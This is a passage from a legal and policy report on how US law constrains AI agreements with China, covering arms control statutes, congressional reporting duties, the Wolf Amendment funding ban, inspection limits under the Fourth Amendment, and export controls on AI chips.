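The Senate has tried to close that second exception. When it consented to treaties on conventional forces in Europe (1991) and chemical weapons (1997), it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. One house cannot repeal a statute by declaration, but senators who follow the declaration could block a bill that approved an arms agreement by simple majority.

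Whether the law reaches a promise about military AI depends mainly on three of its terms.

The statute uses the verb "obligate", which normally implies a legal duty. Spring and Dodge, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the law covered even the non-binding space code, because the code would limit what American forces could do. Practice favours the narrower reading. In 1991 President Bush withdrew all short-range nuclear weapons from navy ships and invited Moscow to respond, without consulting the Senate. The next year he signed an accord that put "politically binding" limits on troop numbers in Europe. Congress added the words "militarily significant" only in 1994, so the statute's wording was stricter when Bush took these steps. No court has settled the matter, but a non-binding pledge on military AI would probably fall outside the provision.

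The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 35* describe arms control as dealing with "armaments of all kinds" but do not list them. A drone that chooses its own targets is clearly an armament, and its targeting software probably counts as part of it. A general-purpose model that plans supply convoys is harder to classify, as is a rule about how weapons are used. For example, requiring an officer to approve each strike would leave every weapon in the arsenal but might slow the drones so much that they lose their purpose.

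The 2024 promise on nuclear launch decisions would fail the "militarily significant" test even if it were binding, because it repeated what the Pentagon already did. The broadest of the three versions of the Shenzhen pledge would probably meet the test, because it could rule out automatic missile defences, while the narrowest would change almost nothing.

A binding ban on autonomous weapons would therefore need a treaty or a statute. A president who wanted to avoid both could point to the words "or any other Act" and argue that a deal resting on the Constitution alone was not made under any act. That argument would be harder to make if the agreement needed funding. Congress has also used the budget to enforce this limit directly. From fiscal 1998, it barred spending on cuts to nuclear forces under the START II treaty until it took effect.

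### What must a president tell Congress?

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after a Senate subcommittee discovered military agreements that the executive had never disclosed. The law required the State Department to send Congress binding agreements within 60 days after they took effect. Administrations could still avoid this requirement by making a promise non-binding, as with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Congress widened the law in 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

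They work as follows:

- An agency that signs a binding agreement or an important non-binding instrument has 15 days to send the text to the State Department.
- Each month the department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees everything signed the month before, with a detailed account of the legal authority.
- It must report again when the commitment takes effect.
- It must publish most texts within 120 days of that date. Classified texts and some military ones are exempt.

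A non-binding instrument counts as important if it is likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The department's regulations mention whether it makes new national commitments, matters to relations with another country, and attracts public or congressional interest. The AI incident channel of September 2026 does all three. If it took effect when it was announced on 25 September, the department had to give Congress the text by the end of October and must publish it by late January 2027.

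An instrument also counts if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the administration's arrangement with El Salvador on holding deported migrants, and the State Department included the text in its May report. The senior minority member can therefore obtain a document even when the majority does not want to request it.

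The law has two gaps that matter for AI. One is an exemption for non-binding instruments signed under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A military subject alone does not trigger the exemption. For example, the State Department reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. But the memorandum on crisis communication between the American and Chinese armed forces, also from the September summit, could well be exempt if it is non-binding. Congress would then receive the text of the Treasury's AI channel but have no right under this law to see the military memorandum.

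The other gap concerns non-binding spoken promises. The executive must put the substance of a binding oral agreement in writing, but the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress wrote no such rule for non-binding ones, and that a court might take the omission as deliberate. Both gaps may apply to the Shenzhen pledge, since it was spoken and concerns the armed forces. A committee's senior Democrat could still write to ask for it, but the department could answer that there was no text to send.

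#### How well does the executive comply?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the first eighteen months of the new system. According to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the State Department reported 90 of the 311 commitments late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. The department did not tell Congress about one agreement from early November 2024 until the end of March 2025. It reported 30 percent of binding agreements late, compared with 25 percent of non-binding instruments. It met its publication deadline only about half the time.

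Unreported instruments may be a bigger problem than late reports. Each month the department asks agencies to submit any non-binding instruments, but it never asks them to confirm that they have none. GAO concluded that nobody can be reasonably sure the list is complete. If an agency forgot to report an exchange with a Chinese laboratory, an auditor would see no sign of the omission.

Congress has also not received the legal explanations it asked for. GAO found that the department gave the same general statement for every non-binding instrument, that Article II lets the president represent the nation and decide how to conduct diplomacy. The department had not asked the agencies what authority they relied on. The Congressional Research Service found that every report published through July 2026 relied on Article II alone, for commitments as different as pacts against foreign disinformation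 and the June 2026 memorandum with Iran. A member of Congress could not learn from such a statement which law allowed a joint AI test with China.

Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, thinks compliance has worsened since March 2025. He partly blames incentives, because diplomats build careers by negotiating agreements and gain nothing by reporting them. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations but resisted asking agencies to confirm that their lists were complete. In May, William Keating and Joaquin Castro introduced a bill to widen the range of documents the department must hand over (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

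A court may do more to improve compliance. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, has sued the department over late and missing texts. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge in Washington let most of the case proceed, reasoning that people suffer a real injury when the government withholds information it is legally required to publish. Judges usually dismiss lawsuits about foreign policy before considering the merits, so the ruling could give outsiders an unusual way to make the government publish an AI agreement.

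Even perfect reporting would reach Congress only after the agreement was signed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls such reporting a poor substitute for affirmative consent. The law supports this view, because the Case-Zablocki Act gives Congress a copy of the agreement but no vote on it.

### The four model agreements under US law

| Model | Can the president act alone? | Must Congress receive a report? | Does it need legislation? |
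|---|---|---|---|
| A. Incident channel | Yes. The 1971 accident agreement with Moscow is a precedent | Yes, unless it is non-binding and rests on defence or intelligence authority | Only to make companies report incidents, or for extra money |
| B. Human-involvement pledge | Yes, if it is non-binding; the president commands the armed forces | Yes, if it is binding. Doubtful if it is a spoken political pledge or rests on Pentagon authority | A statute or a treaty, if it is binding and limits forces significantly |
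| C. Joint safety testing | Partly. Agencies can exchange their own methods and invite companies to help | Yes, with the same exemption as Model A | Yes, to compel companies or to lift a legal ban on sharing |
| D. Verified training cap | No | Yes, soon after signing | Yes, by every route |

Models A and B raise few legal difficulties in their simplest forms because they direct only the government's own staff. A president could make either one binding to reassure Beijing, but would then have a clearer duty to report it. The legality of Model C depends on who owns the system being tested. An agency can explain how it looks for dangerous capabilities, but it has no general power to hand over a company's AI model, and separate laws restrict both dealings with China and technology exports.

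Model D would change what private companies may do on their own premises. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who limited AI training by decree, citing a promise to China, would face the same objection. Existing statutes might support smaller measures. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made developers report their largest training runs, which is a much lighter burden than a ban. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

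The Arms Control and Disarmament Act lets the Secretary of State plan inspection systems and their funding, but put them into effect only "as authorized by law". An administration could therefore design an AI inspectorate and negotiate its rules before any vote, but it could not send out inspectors without legal authorization.

As a treaty, Model D would need the votes of up to 67 senators, then a statute passed by both houses to provide the money and penalties. As a congressional-executive agreement, it could pass in a single bill that approved the text, set up the chip registry, fixed the penalties and authorised the spending. In practice, that bill would need 60 senators and a majority of the House. The single bill looks easier, and it avoids the risk of ratifying a cap that Congress then fails to enforce. Supporters of a treaty could reply that arms control agreements have usually gone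 to the Senate as treaties, and that the cap would be a security agreement if it also bound the Pentagon's training runs. Either form would satisfy the 1961 law.

#### Inspectors at the door

No route lets the government override the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot take away constitutional rights. Inspections under Model D would therefore have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment even if the Senate approved them unanimously.

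The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant. A federal statute allowed the inspection, but the Supreme Court sided with the owner. However, the Court made such warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence that the firm broke the law, only proof that the site was selected under a neutral plan, such as a schedule or a random draw.

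The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, on the theory that anyone who enters them expects to be watched. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, and data centres would probably not qualify today. Congress could license the largest data centres and argue later that they had become closely regulated. That argument would be weakest for the smallest sites that the draft by Scher and colleagues would cover.

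The easier kind of warrant works well for routine visits to sites on a registry, but not for challenge inspections of suspect sites. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required an ordinary criminal warrant, with probable cause, for any challenge inspection that an owner refused. Under a similar rule for AI, China might reasonably doubt the value of its right to demand an inspection. A suspicion drawn from secret intelligence might never meet that standard in an American court, and the owner could stop the training run and move the chips while lawyers argued.

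Scher and colleagues propose stationing people beside the chips in the early years. A warrant might not cover this, because warrants normally authorise searches and a resident monitor is closer to an occupation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The government must pay compensation for a taking. But the Court left room for the state to require inspections as a condition of a licence. Congress's safest course would therefore be to require a licence for large computing clusters, with monitoring as a condition. Nobody has tested how far such a condition could go, particularly if the monitors worked for an international body or a rival government.

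A data-centre owner facing an inspector would have little trouble getting a court to hear its case, because it would be defending its own property, whereas the opponents of NAFTA were asking judges to choose between two forms of agreement. An injunction for even one large operator could leave the United States in breach of the cap before the first inspection took place.

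## Can Congress stop the executive from talking to China?

A president can discuss AI with Beijing without a vote in Congress, but Congress funds the salaries, travel and meetings of the officials who hold the talks. Congress has already used this power to limit contact with China. The Wolf Amendment, a condition attached to yearly spending acts since 2011, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from most bilateral work with China. OSTP defied the ban three weeks after it became law, on the advice of the Justice Department. The dispute that followed is the best available evidence of what would happen if Congress tried to stop AI talks.

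### From a trip to China to a spending ban

NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, visited China in October 2010 to explore joint space projects, with the Obama White House's support. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman and persistent critic of China's human-rights record, objected. A published debate, *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), contains two explanations for the ban that followed. Dan Hart, a former space executive, attributes it to a personal dispute and cites Bolden's recollection that Wolf "was going to make us pay". Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, blames Bolden's refusal to brief Congress on his visits and says Obama's conciliatory approach to Beijing had alarmed Democrats too.

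Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that funds both NASA and OSTP. He put the ban into section 1340 of an act that funded the federal government for the rest of the 2011 fiscal year. A president cannot veto a single clause, so Obama could have stopped the ban only by vetoing the entire act. He signed it on 15 April 2011.

Section 1340 barred the two agencies from using the act's money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. Only a later law could authorise an exception. Congress has renewed the ban ever since, and neither party has used its majority to remove it, though votes on whole spending acts are weak evidence of support for a single clause.

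### How the exemptions work

The 2026 version is section 526 of the act that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. The act became law on 23 January as *Public Law 119–74* (2026). The text that the House considered on 8 January, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), names only NASA and OSTP. Earlier versions also named the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy.

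The act's funding year ended on 30 September. A stopgap law now funds the government until 11 December, according to *Legislative Checklist 119th Congress* (2026). Stopgap laws normally keep the previous year's conditions, so the ban presumably still applies. It will lapse unless Congress repeats it in the next full-year act.

The ban still allows many contacts. NASA officials may meet their Chinese counterparts at the United Nations or international conferences, because those contacts are multilateral. Other agencies may deal with China directly. As Cheng notes, the US weather and ocean agency has often worked with Chinese counterparts on space weather, and a military unit that tracks satellites warns China about possible collisions.

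NASA and OSTP can also exempt a bilateral activity by certifying it. After consulting the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the agency must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of transferring to China any technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights violations. The agency must send the certification to the FBI and the Appropriations committees of both houses at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and time. The committees do not vote on it, but the notice period gives a chairman who objects time to call the agency's director. The text makes the agency responsible for certifying, although Wolf himself now describes the FBI as doing so.

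NASA used this procedure for lunar samples. China had invited foreign scientists to apply for rock and soil that its Chang'e 5 probe brought back from the Moon in 2020. Before NASA-funded researchers could apply, NASA had to certify to Congress that their access would not threaten national security, which it did in late 2023. Hart, who attributes the samples to the later Chang'e 6 mission, asks whether anyone really believed receiving Moon rocks could endanger the United States.

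The exemption can therefore work when material comes into the United States and little information goes out. Joint AI testing would be much harder to certify, because a useful finding about how a model fails is also information about how to attack it, and even a small risk would fail the "no risk" requirement.

### The $3,500 test case

In Washington on 6 May 2011, OSTP's director, John Holdren, opened a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister, Wan Gang. They discussed Chinese rules on government purchasing and intellectual property, which American companies considered unfair. Two days later OSTP hosted a dinner for the Chinese guests. On 9 and 10 May Holdren spoke at a larger meeting, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, whose American hosts were the Treasury and the State Department. OSTP estimated that the week cost it about $3,500, including the dinner and the time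 of nine employees.

The day after the meetings ended, Wolf asked GAO, Congress's auditor, for a legal opinion. Armstrong (2011), a senior GAO lawyer, explained the findings to a House subcommittee in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. GAO found that OSTP had plainly broken the ban and had also broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided. When Congress rules out a purpose, the amount available for it is zero, so the $3,500 OSTP spent was over the limit.

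OSTP replied that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to the meetings, without denying that it covered them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, had told OSTP it could go ahead. The office set out its reasons in writing that September.

SpaceNews reported that Wolf then asked Attorney General Eric Holder to hold Holdren "to full account". Holdren had followed the advice of Holder's own Justice Department, and there is no sign that Holder acted against him.

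Congress could cut OSTP's budget without Holder's help. In July the House Appropriations Committee had approved only $3 million for OSTP, less than half of its $6.6 million budget, and accused the office of disrespect for Congress. The Senate preferred $6 million, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* (2011). The final act provided $4.5 million, as NASA Watch's *Congress Slashes Budget of White House Science Office* reports. The $2.1 million cut was 600 times what OSTP had spent on the meetings.

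The same act renewed the ban but softened it. APS, a society of physicists, reported that OSTP could hold a meeting if it confirmed that no sensitive technology would be transferred and gave Congress two weeks' notice. By April 2012 Holdren had agreed to give 30 days' notice of bilateral meetings, and a spending bill for 2013 granted OSTP the full $5.85 million it had requested, according to Physics Today's *Congressman and White House science adviser settle rift over China policy* (2012). The executive could continue its talks while giving Congress advance notice, which Congress does not receive for most agreements.

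NASA reacted to the same law in the opposite way. Bolden told Congress that NASA had suspended all activities with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cancelled a return visit by senior Chinese officials, and stopped receiving satellite-tracking data from ground stations in China. It also refused requests for bilateral work that another agency would have funded.

### Who has the better constitutional argument?

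The Constitution lets the president receive ambassadors, appoint American ones and make treaties with the Senate's consent. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011) infers from these powers, and from long practice, that the president alone decides when the United States negotiates, on what subjects and through whom. Sending a well-known scientist to a meeting can show Beijing how much Washington cares about the subject, so a ban on doing so removes a diplomatic tool. The same power covers what diplomats need, such as staff preparation, travel, translation and customary gifts.

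In the department's view, it makes no difference that Congress acted by withholding money, because Congress cannot use a spending condition to control something it could not control by a direct order. The opinion cites a Supreme Court justice's remark rejecting the idea that Congress could obstruct pardons by denying the president funds for pen and paper.

The case for Congress rests on the Constitution's rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. GAO gave the ban a heavy presumption of validity because both houses had passed it and the president had signed it. But GAO also held that only courts may judge whether a statute is constitutional, so it applied the ban as written and did not answer the Justice Department's main argument.

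The Justice Department's argument is most convincing when applied to the talks themselves. If Congress could decide which officials may speak to Beijing, and about what, it could take over much of the negotiation through conditions on spending. But the authorities the department cites are weaker than its conclusion. Many are its own earlier opinions and presidents' objections to bills, which show only that the executive has long claimed this power. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognise foreign governments, but it declined to endorse the much broader power over diplomacy that the executive had claimed.

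GAO's position also protects Congress's power over spending. If an agency's lawyers could set aside any spending limit that touched on diplomacy, Congress would struggle to control money for a growing share of government work, since science, trade and policing all involve foreign officials.

The two sides differ less over what happens after the talks. The Justice Department accepts that Congress may refuse to fund the implementation of an agreement, as long as the work is not diplomatic. For example, Congress could stop OSTP from joining a conference at which American businesses planned how to meet energy targets, even if OSTP had negotiated those targets with China, but it could not stop officials from checking how well an agreement was working in order to prepare for the next round of talks. The opinion also assumes that Congress has given the agency money for such work in general. It does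 not suggest that Congress must fund OSTP generously, so the 2012 budget cut raised no similar constitutional problem.

In October 2011 GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the ban, and none appears to have ruled on it since. A case would be hard to bring because a dinner for Chinese officials rarely injures anyone who could sue, and the Justice Department, which would prosecute a breach of the Antideficiency Act, has already said that the diplomatic uses are lawful. So each side continues to act on its own view of the law.

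### How well has NASA enforced the ban?

In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China published an investigation, *Research Security for America's Future in Space*. NASA had told the committee that it had issued fewer than 50 certifications since the ban began, covering conferences, meetings and some research. The committee's staff compared that number with a decade of scientific papers that credited NASA funding and whose authors all worked at American or Chinese institutions. After excluding papers that only used NASA's data or had exceptionally long author lists, they were left with hundreds of possible violations. Some of the Chinese authors worked at universities with close ties to the defence industry.

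In one case, Arizona State University repeatedly certified that a grant-funded project included no collaboration with China. A researcher on the project had not disclosed a position at an institute belonging to China's main nuclear-weapons research complex. The university later listed a paper with Chinese co-authors among the grant's results. According to the committee, NASA reviewed the grant and concluded that the certifications appeared to be false.

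The committee wants NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department to jointly investigate the papers. It also wants NASA to suspend universities that repeatedly break the rules, and praises the agency for setting up a research security office and tightening its grant terms.

The contrast between 50 certificates and hundreds of papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist may do the research in the United States and move to a Chinese university before publication, so that the paper lists both employers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises research institutions, criticises the committee for overlooking this possibility. The firm also finds no direct support in the statute for NASA's view, added to its guidebook for applicants in 2021, that every Chinese university counts as "China". The committee itself treats the papers as leads for further inquiry and asks NASA for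 clearer guidance on ambiguous cases.

Even if many of the papers turn out to be lawful, the ban seems to have restrained NASA officials more reliably than NASA-funded scientists. Officials must arrange meetings with a foreign government through their agency, while professors can begin a collaboration by email. For years, NASA did not systematically check what those professors published.

### Did the ban change China's behaviour?

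Hart argues that the ban failed at everything it was meant to do, since China neither improved its human-rights policies nor slowed its space programme. He thinks exclusion from the International Space Station strengthened China's resolve to build its own station, which is now in operation. He also argues that export controls already protect sensitive technology, so the ban mostly adds paperwork and discourages NASA from proposing anything. Finally, he sees a danger to astronauts. The two countries have promised to help each other's crews in an emergency, but a Chinese astronaut could not supply oxygen to an American without the right connector and pressure setting.

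Cheng replies that China planned its space station in 1992, nearly twenty years before the ban. He doubts that any American policy could have held back a programme that Chinese leaders have treated as a national priority since 1958. He also argues that cooperation would mean working with the Chinese military, which runs much of the programme. He thinks friendly space projects follow better relations rather than create them, and notes that the International Space Station came after the Soviet collapse. Hart counters by pointing to the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet crews met in orbit during the Cold War.

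Cheng has the better evidence on the space station, since a plan from 1992 cannot be a response to a law from 2011. The ban might still have made China more determined, as Hart suggests, but neither offers a way to test that. Apollo–Soyuz shows that rivals can cooperate, although relations had already begun to thaw when the two governments agreed to the mission.

They largely agree on human rights. Hart sees no improvement, and Cheng does not claim one. Cheng defends the ban as a guard against excessive optimism, and points out that Washington has kept other sanctions on China for longer without demanding proof that they work. The ban's clearest effect was on the United States, whose bilateral civil space projects with China fell almost to nothing. Even Hart would not repeal the ban unilaterally, because Beijing would get a concession without giving anything in return. He would first negotiate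 small agreements, for example on rescuing astronauts, and then repeal it.

### What the Wolf Amendment means for AI talks

OSTP has a leading role in American AI policy. It helped write the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and its staff would be natural members of a delegation to discuss AI safety with China. Under section 526 they would need a certificate first, unless the administration relied on the 2011 opinion and sent them without one.

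There is no evidence that the ban affected the choice of who leads the talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led them in 2024 and the Treasury led them in 2026, and the ban covers none of the three. A simpler explanation for the Treasury's role is that the 2026 talks were part of trade consultations Bessent was already running. Still, the arrangement avoids the legal problem. In 2011 the Treasury could lawfully host a dialogue with China, but OSTP broke the ban by taking part in it.

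The Commerce Department, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models, is also free to work with China. Section 532 of the same act requires only that it report to the Appropriations committees every three months on its employees' official trips there. The Pentagon has less freedom. Since fiscal 2000, as Cheng explains, Congress has barred military contacts that might give the Chinese armed forces "inappropriate exposure" to subjects including nuclear operations and surveillance. Talks about human control of military AI could easily touch on both.

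#### A wider ban

Congress could write a version of the Wolf Amendment that covers AI and applies to every agency. This version would need broader wording, because the Wolf Amendment (section 526) covers only money from its own act. The same act has an example of broader wording in its clause on moving prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States, which applies to money from "this or any other Act". The table shows how an AI version of the ban, with the Wolf Amendment's exemptions, would affect the four model agreements.

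| Model | If the ban applied as written | If the Justice Department's view prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Incident channel | Officials could not set it up or run it without a certificate | Officials could negotiate it and probably use it; Congress could refuse money for collecting reports from companies |
| B. Human-involvement pledge | Officials could not negotiate it without a certificate, but the president could still order US forces to keep people involved | The president could negotiate and announce it |
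| C. Joint safety testing | Blocked in most cases, because few tests would meet the "no risk" standard | Officials could discuss methods and negotiate terms, but Congress could block the tests themselves |
| D. Verified training cap | Blocked until Congress passed a law authorising it | Officials could negotiate a text, but inspections would need a new law and money anyway |

Under the Justice Department's view, the ban would limit talks and pledges the least, since they already need no vote, and joint technical work the most. Under either view, it would not cover multilateral meetings. It would not apply to privately funded companies or unofficial experts unless Congress also wrote it into their federal grants and contracts.

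A funding ban could deter more contact than it can legally prevent. An official who knowingly breaks the Antideficiency Act can face prosecution, and a legal opinion from one administration offers limited reassurance because the next can withdraw it. Many agencies would probably turn down even permitted contacts, as NASA did in 2011. Senior political appointees would then still attend the talks, but without the specialists who understand AI failures.

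Congress could control what the government promises without stopping it from talking by copying section 537 of the 2026 act. That clause bars spending the act's money to implement the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States signed in 2013, until the Senate approves the treaty. A similar clause for AI would let diplomats negotiate freely but withhold money for joint testing or inspections until Congress had voted. It would also be easier to defend in court than a ban on talks, since the Justice Department accepts that Congress can restrict implementation.

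No widely reported bill would forbid officials to discuss AI with China. The closest proposals concern space and research. A July 2025 bill from Representative Daniel Webster would restate the Wolf Amendment in a separate law covering NASA, OSTP and the National Space Council, according to congress.wiki (2025). The SIRA Act, which Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced in May 2026, would stop researchers on federally funded projects from working with organisations on US government restricted lists. It would cover AI research at universities but would not stop Bessent from meeting Chinese officials.

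## How do export controls and research-security rules limit cooperation?

An American scientist can meet a Chinese colleague to discuss AI risks without an export licence, but may need one for what they hand over or explain at the meeting. Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge, regardless of who funded the work. Research-security rules are meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting a country's research, and mostly bind people and institutions that receive public money. Joint safety testing (Model C) could fall under both sets of rules.

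### What US export law controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products and knowledge with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against any exchange whose legal status is unclear.

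The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a security risk. Most of them cannot receive even ordinary American software or unpublished technical information without a licence. The list can grow quickly. The Commerce Department added 140 companies in December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. In March 2025 the Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that also works on AI safety, saying it supported China's military modernisation. The academy rejected the accusation. The Wire China reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks.

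Officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decide who is on the list. They can add an organisation by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one. One department could therefore keep the academy on the list after the two presidents had agreed to cooperate, unless the White House overruled it.

The controls also apply inside the United States. If an American company explains controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country. Permanent US residents are exempt. According to an article in Lawfare, this slows down tests of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or EU citizens, and sharing certain biological information with them in a San Francisco office can require government authorisation. That can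 take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish testing sooner.

Published information is exempt from export controls. Once a paper is openly available, anyone may send it to anyone, including an organisation on the Entity List. The exemption also covers drafts sent to foreign co-authors if they are intended for publication. A related exemption covers fundamental research as long as the researchers are free to publish the results, so a company that requires its partner to keep the results secret loses this exemption.

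Export rules for AI models have changed several times. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill to make it easier for the president to limit exports of AI models, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs*. The bill never became law. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The Trump administration removed that category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

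The government had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models that June, so it can evidently still restrict individual models even with the category removed. According to another Lawfare article, a ban on access by foreign nationals would prevent most engineers at American AI companies from using their own companies' best models.

### Two laboratories compare their tests

Suppose an American AI company and a Chinese university laboratory want to compare how they test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone grow a pathogen. The university is not on any restricted list. The table shows roughly how US law would treat each exchange, and what would change if the partner were the Beijing Academy.

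| What the American company would share | With the unlisted university | With the Beijing Academy |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper or public test | No licence | No licence |
| A draft for a co-author, meant for open publication | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Unpublished software that runs and scores a test | Often no licence | Licence, probably refused |
| Unpublished details of how to produce a controlled pathogen | Licence | Licence, probably refused |
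| The weights of a leading closed model | Depends on the model and any government order | Licence, probably refused |
| Advanced chips to run the tests | Licence; the strongest chips are off limits | Licence, probably refused |
| Classified findings | Barred | Barred |

The publication exemption helps least with the most useful material, such as tests of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons. A good test contains questions that nobody should post online. Publishing them would also let developers train a model on the answers, making its score a poor measure of its abilities.

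The laboratories could avoid much of this by publishing the method and keeping the questions secret. Each would write its own questions, test its own models and publish the scores. This would probably need no American licence, although the Chinese laboratory would have to check Chinese export and data laws. But neither side could verify the other's results unless one of them handed over questions or gave access to a model, which would bring back the licensing problem.

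### The fight over chips

Members of Congress who said little about the AI dialogue have fought the administration over chips for most of the year. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then reversed the ban within months. That December it announced that China could buy the far more powerful H200.

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains the rule that followed in January. The Commerce Department had refused licences for the H200 chip by default, and now it would consider each application on its merits. Shipments to China could not exceed half of the chip's US sales, and exporters had to attest that their customers had checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was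 better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to build its own. Critics replied that nobody could verify what happened to the chips inside China, and that the cap would still allow nearly 900,000 chips to be shipped there.

Trump said he and Xi discussed both H200 chips and "standard guardrails" for AI at their summit in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The article reports that Washington had just cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. None of those chips had shipped. In November, Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne.

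#### The November restrictions

The politics changed that month, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China and suspect the former executive of spying, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing a "developing consensus" in Congress to limit chip exports.

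On 16 November the Commerce Department filed new restrictions on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

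The threshold for "a large amount" equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small joint safety test would use far fewer, though a data centre that already served big Chinese customers might need a licence anyway. The threshold is nearly fifty times the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a verified training cap (Model D) would apply to much smaller amounts of computing power.

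The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that it had not written. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China, so the same officials are now involved in both safety talks and chip restrictions.

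Trump has hinted that diplomacy already affects enforcement. In the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), he suggests that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

#### Where the AI OVERWATCH Act stands

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some of this discretion away from the president. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China's government objected to the act and two other chip measures that month (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

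On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By that account, the bill would ban for at least 18 months sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

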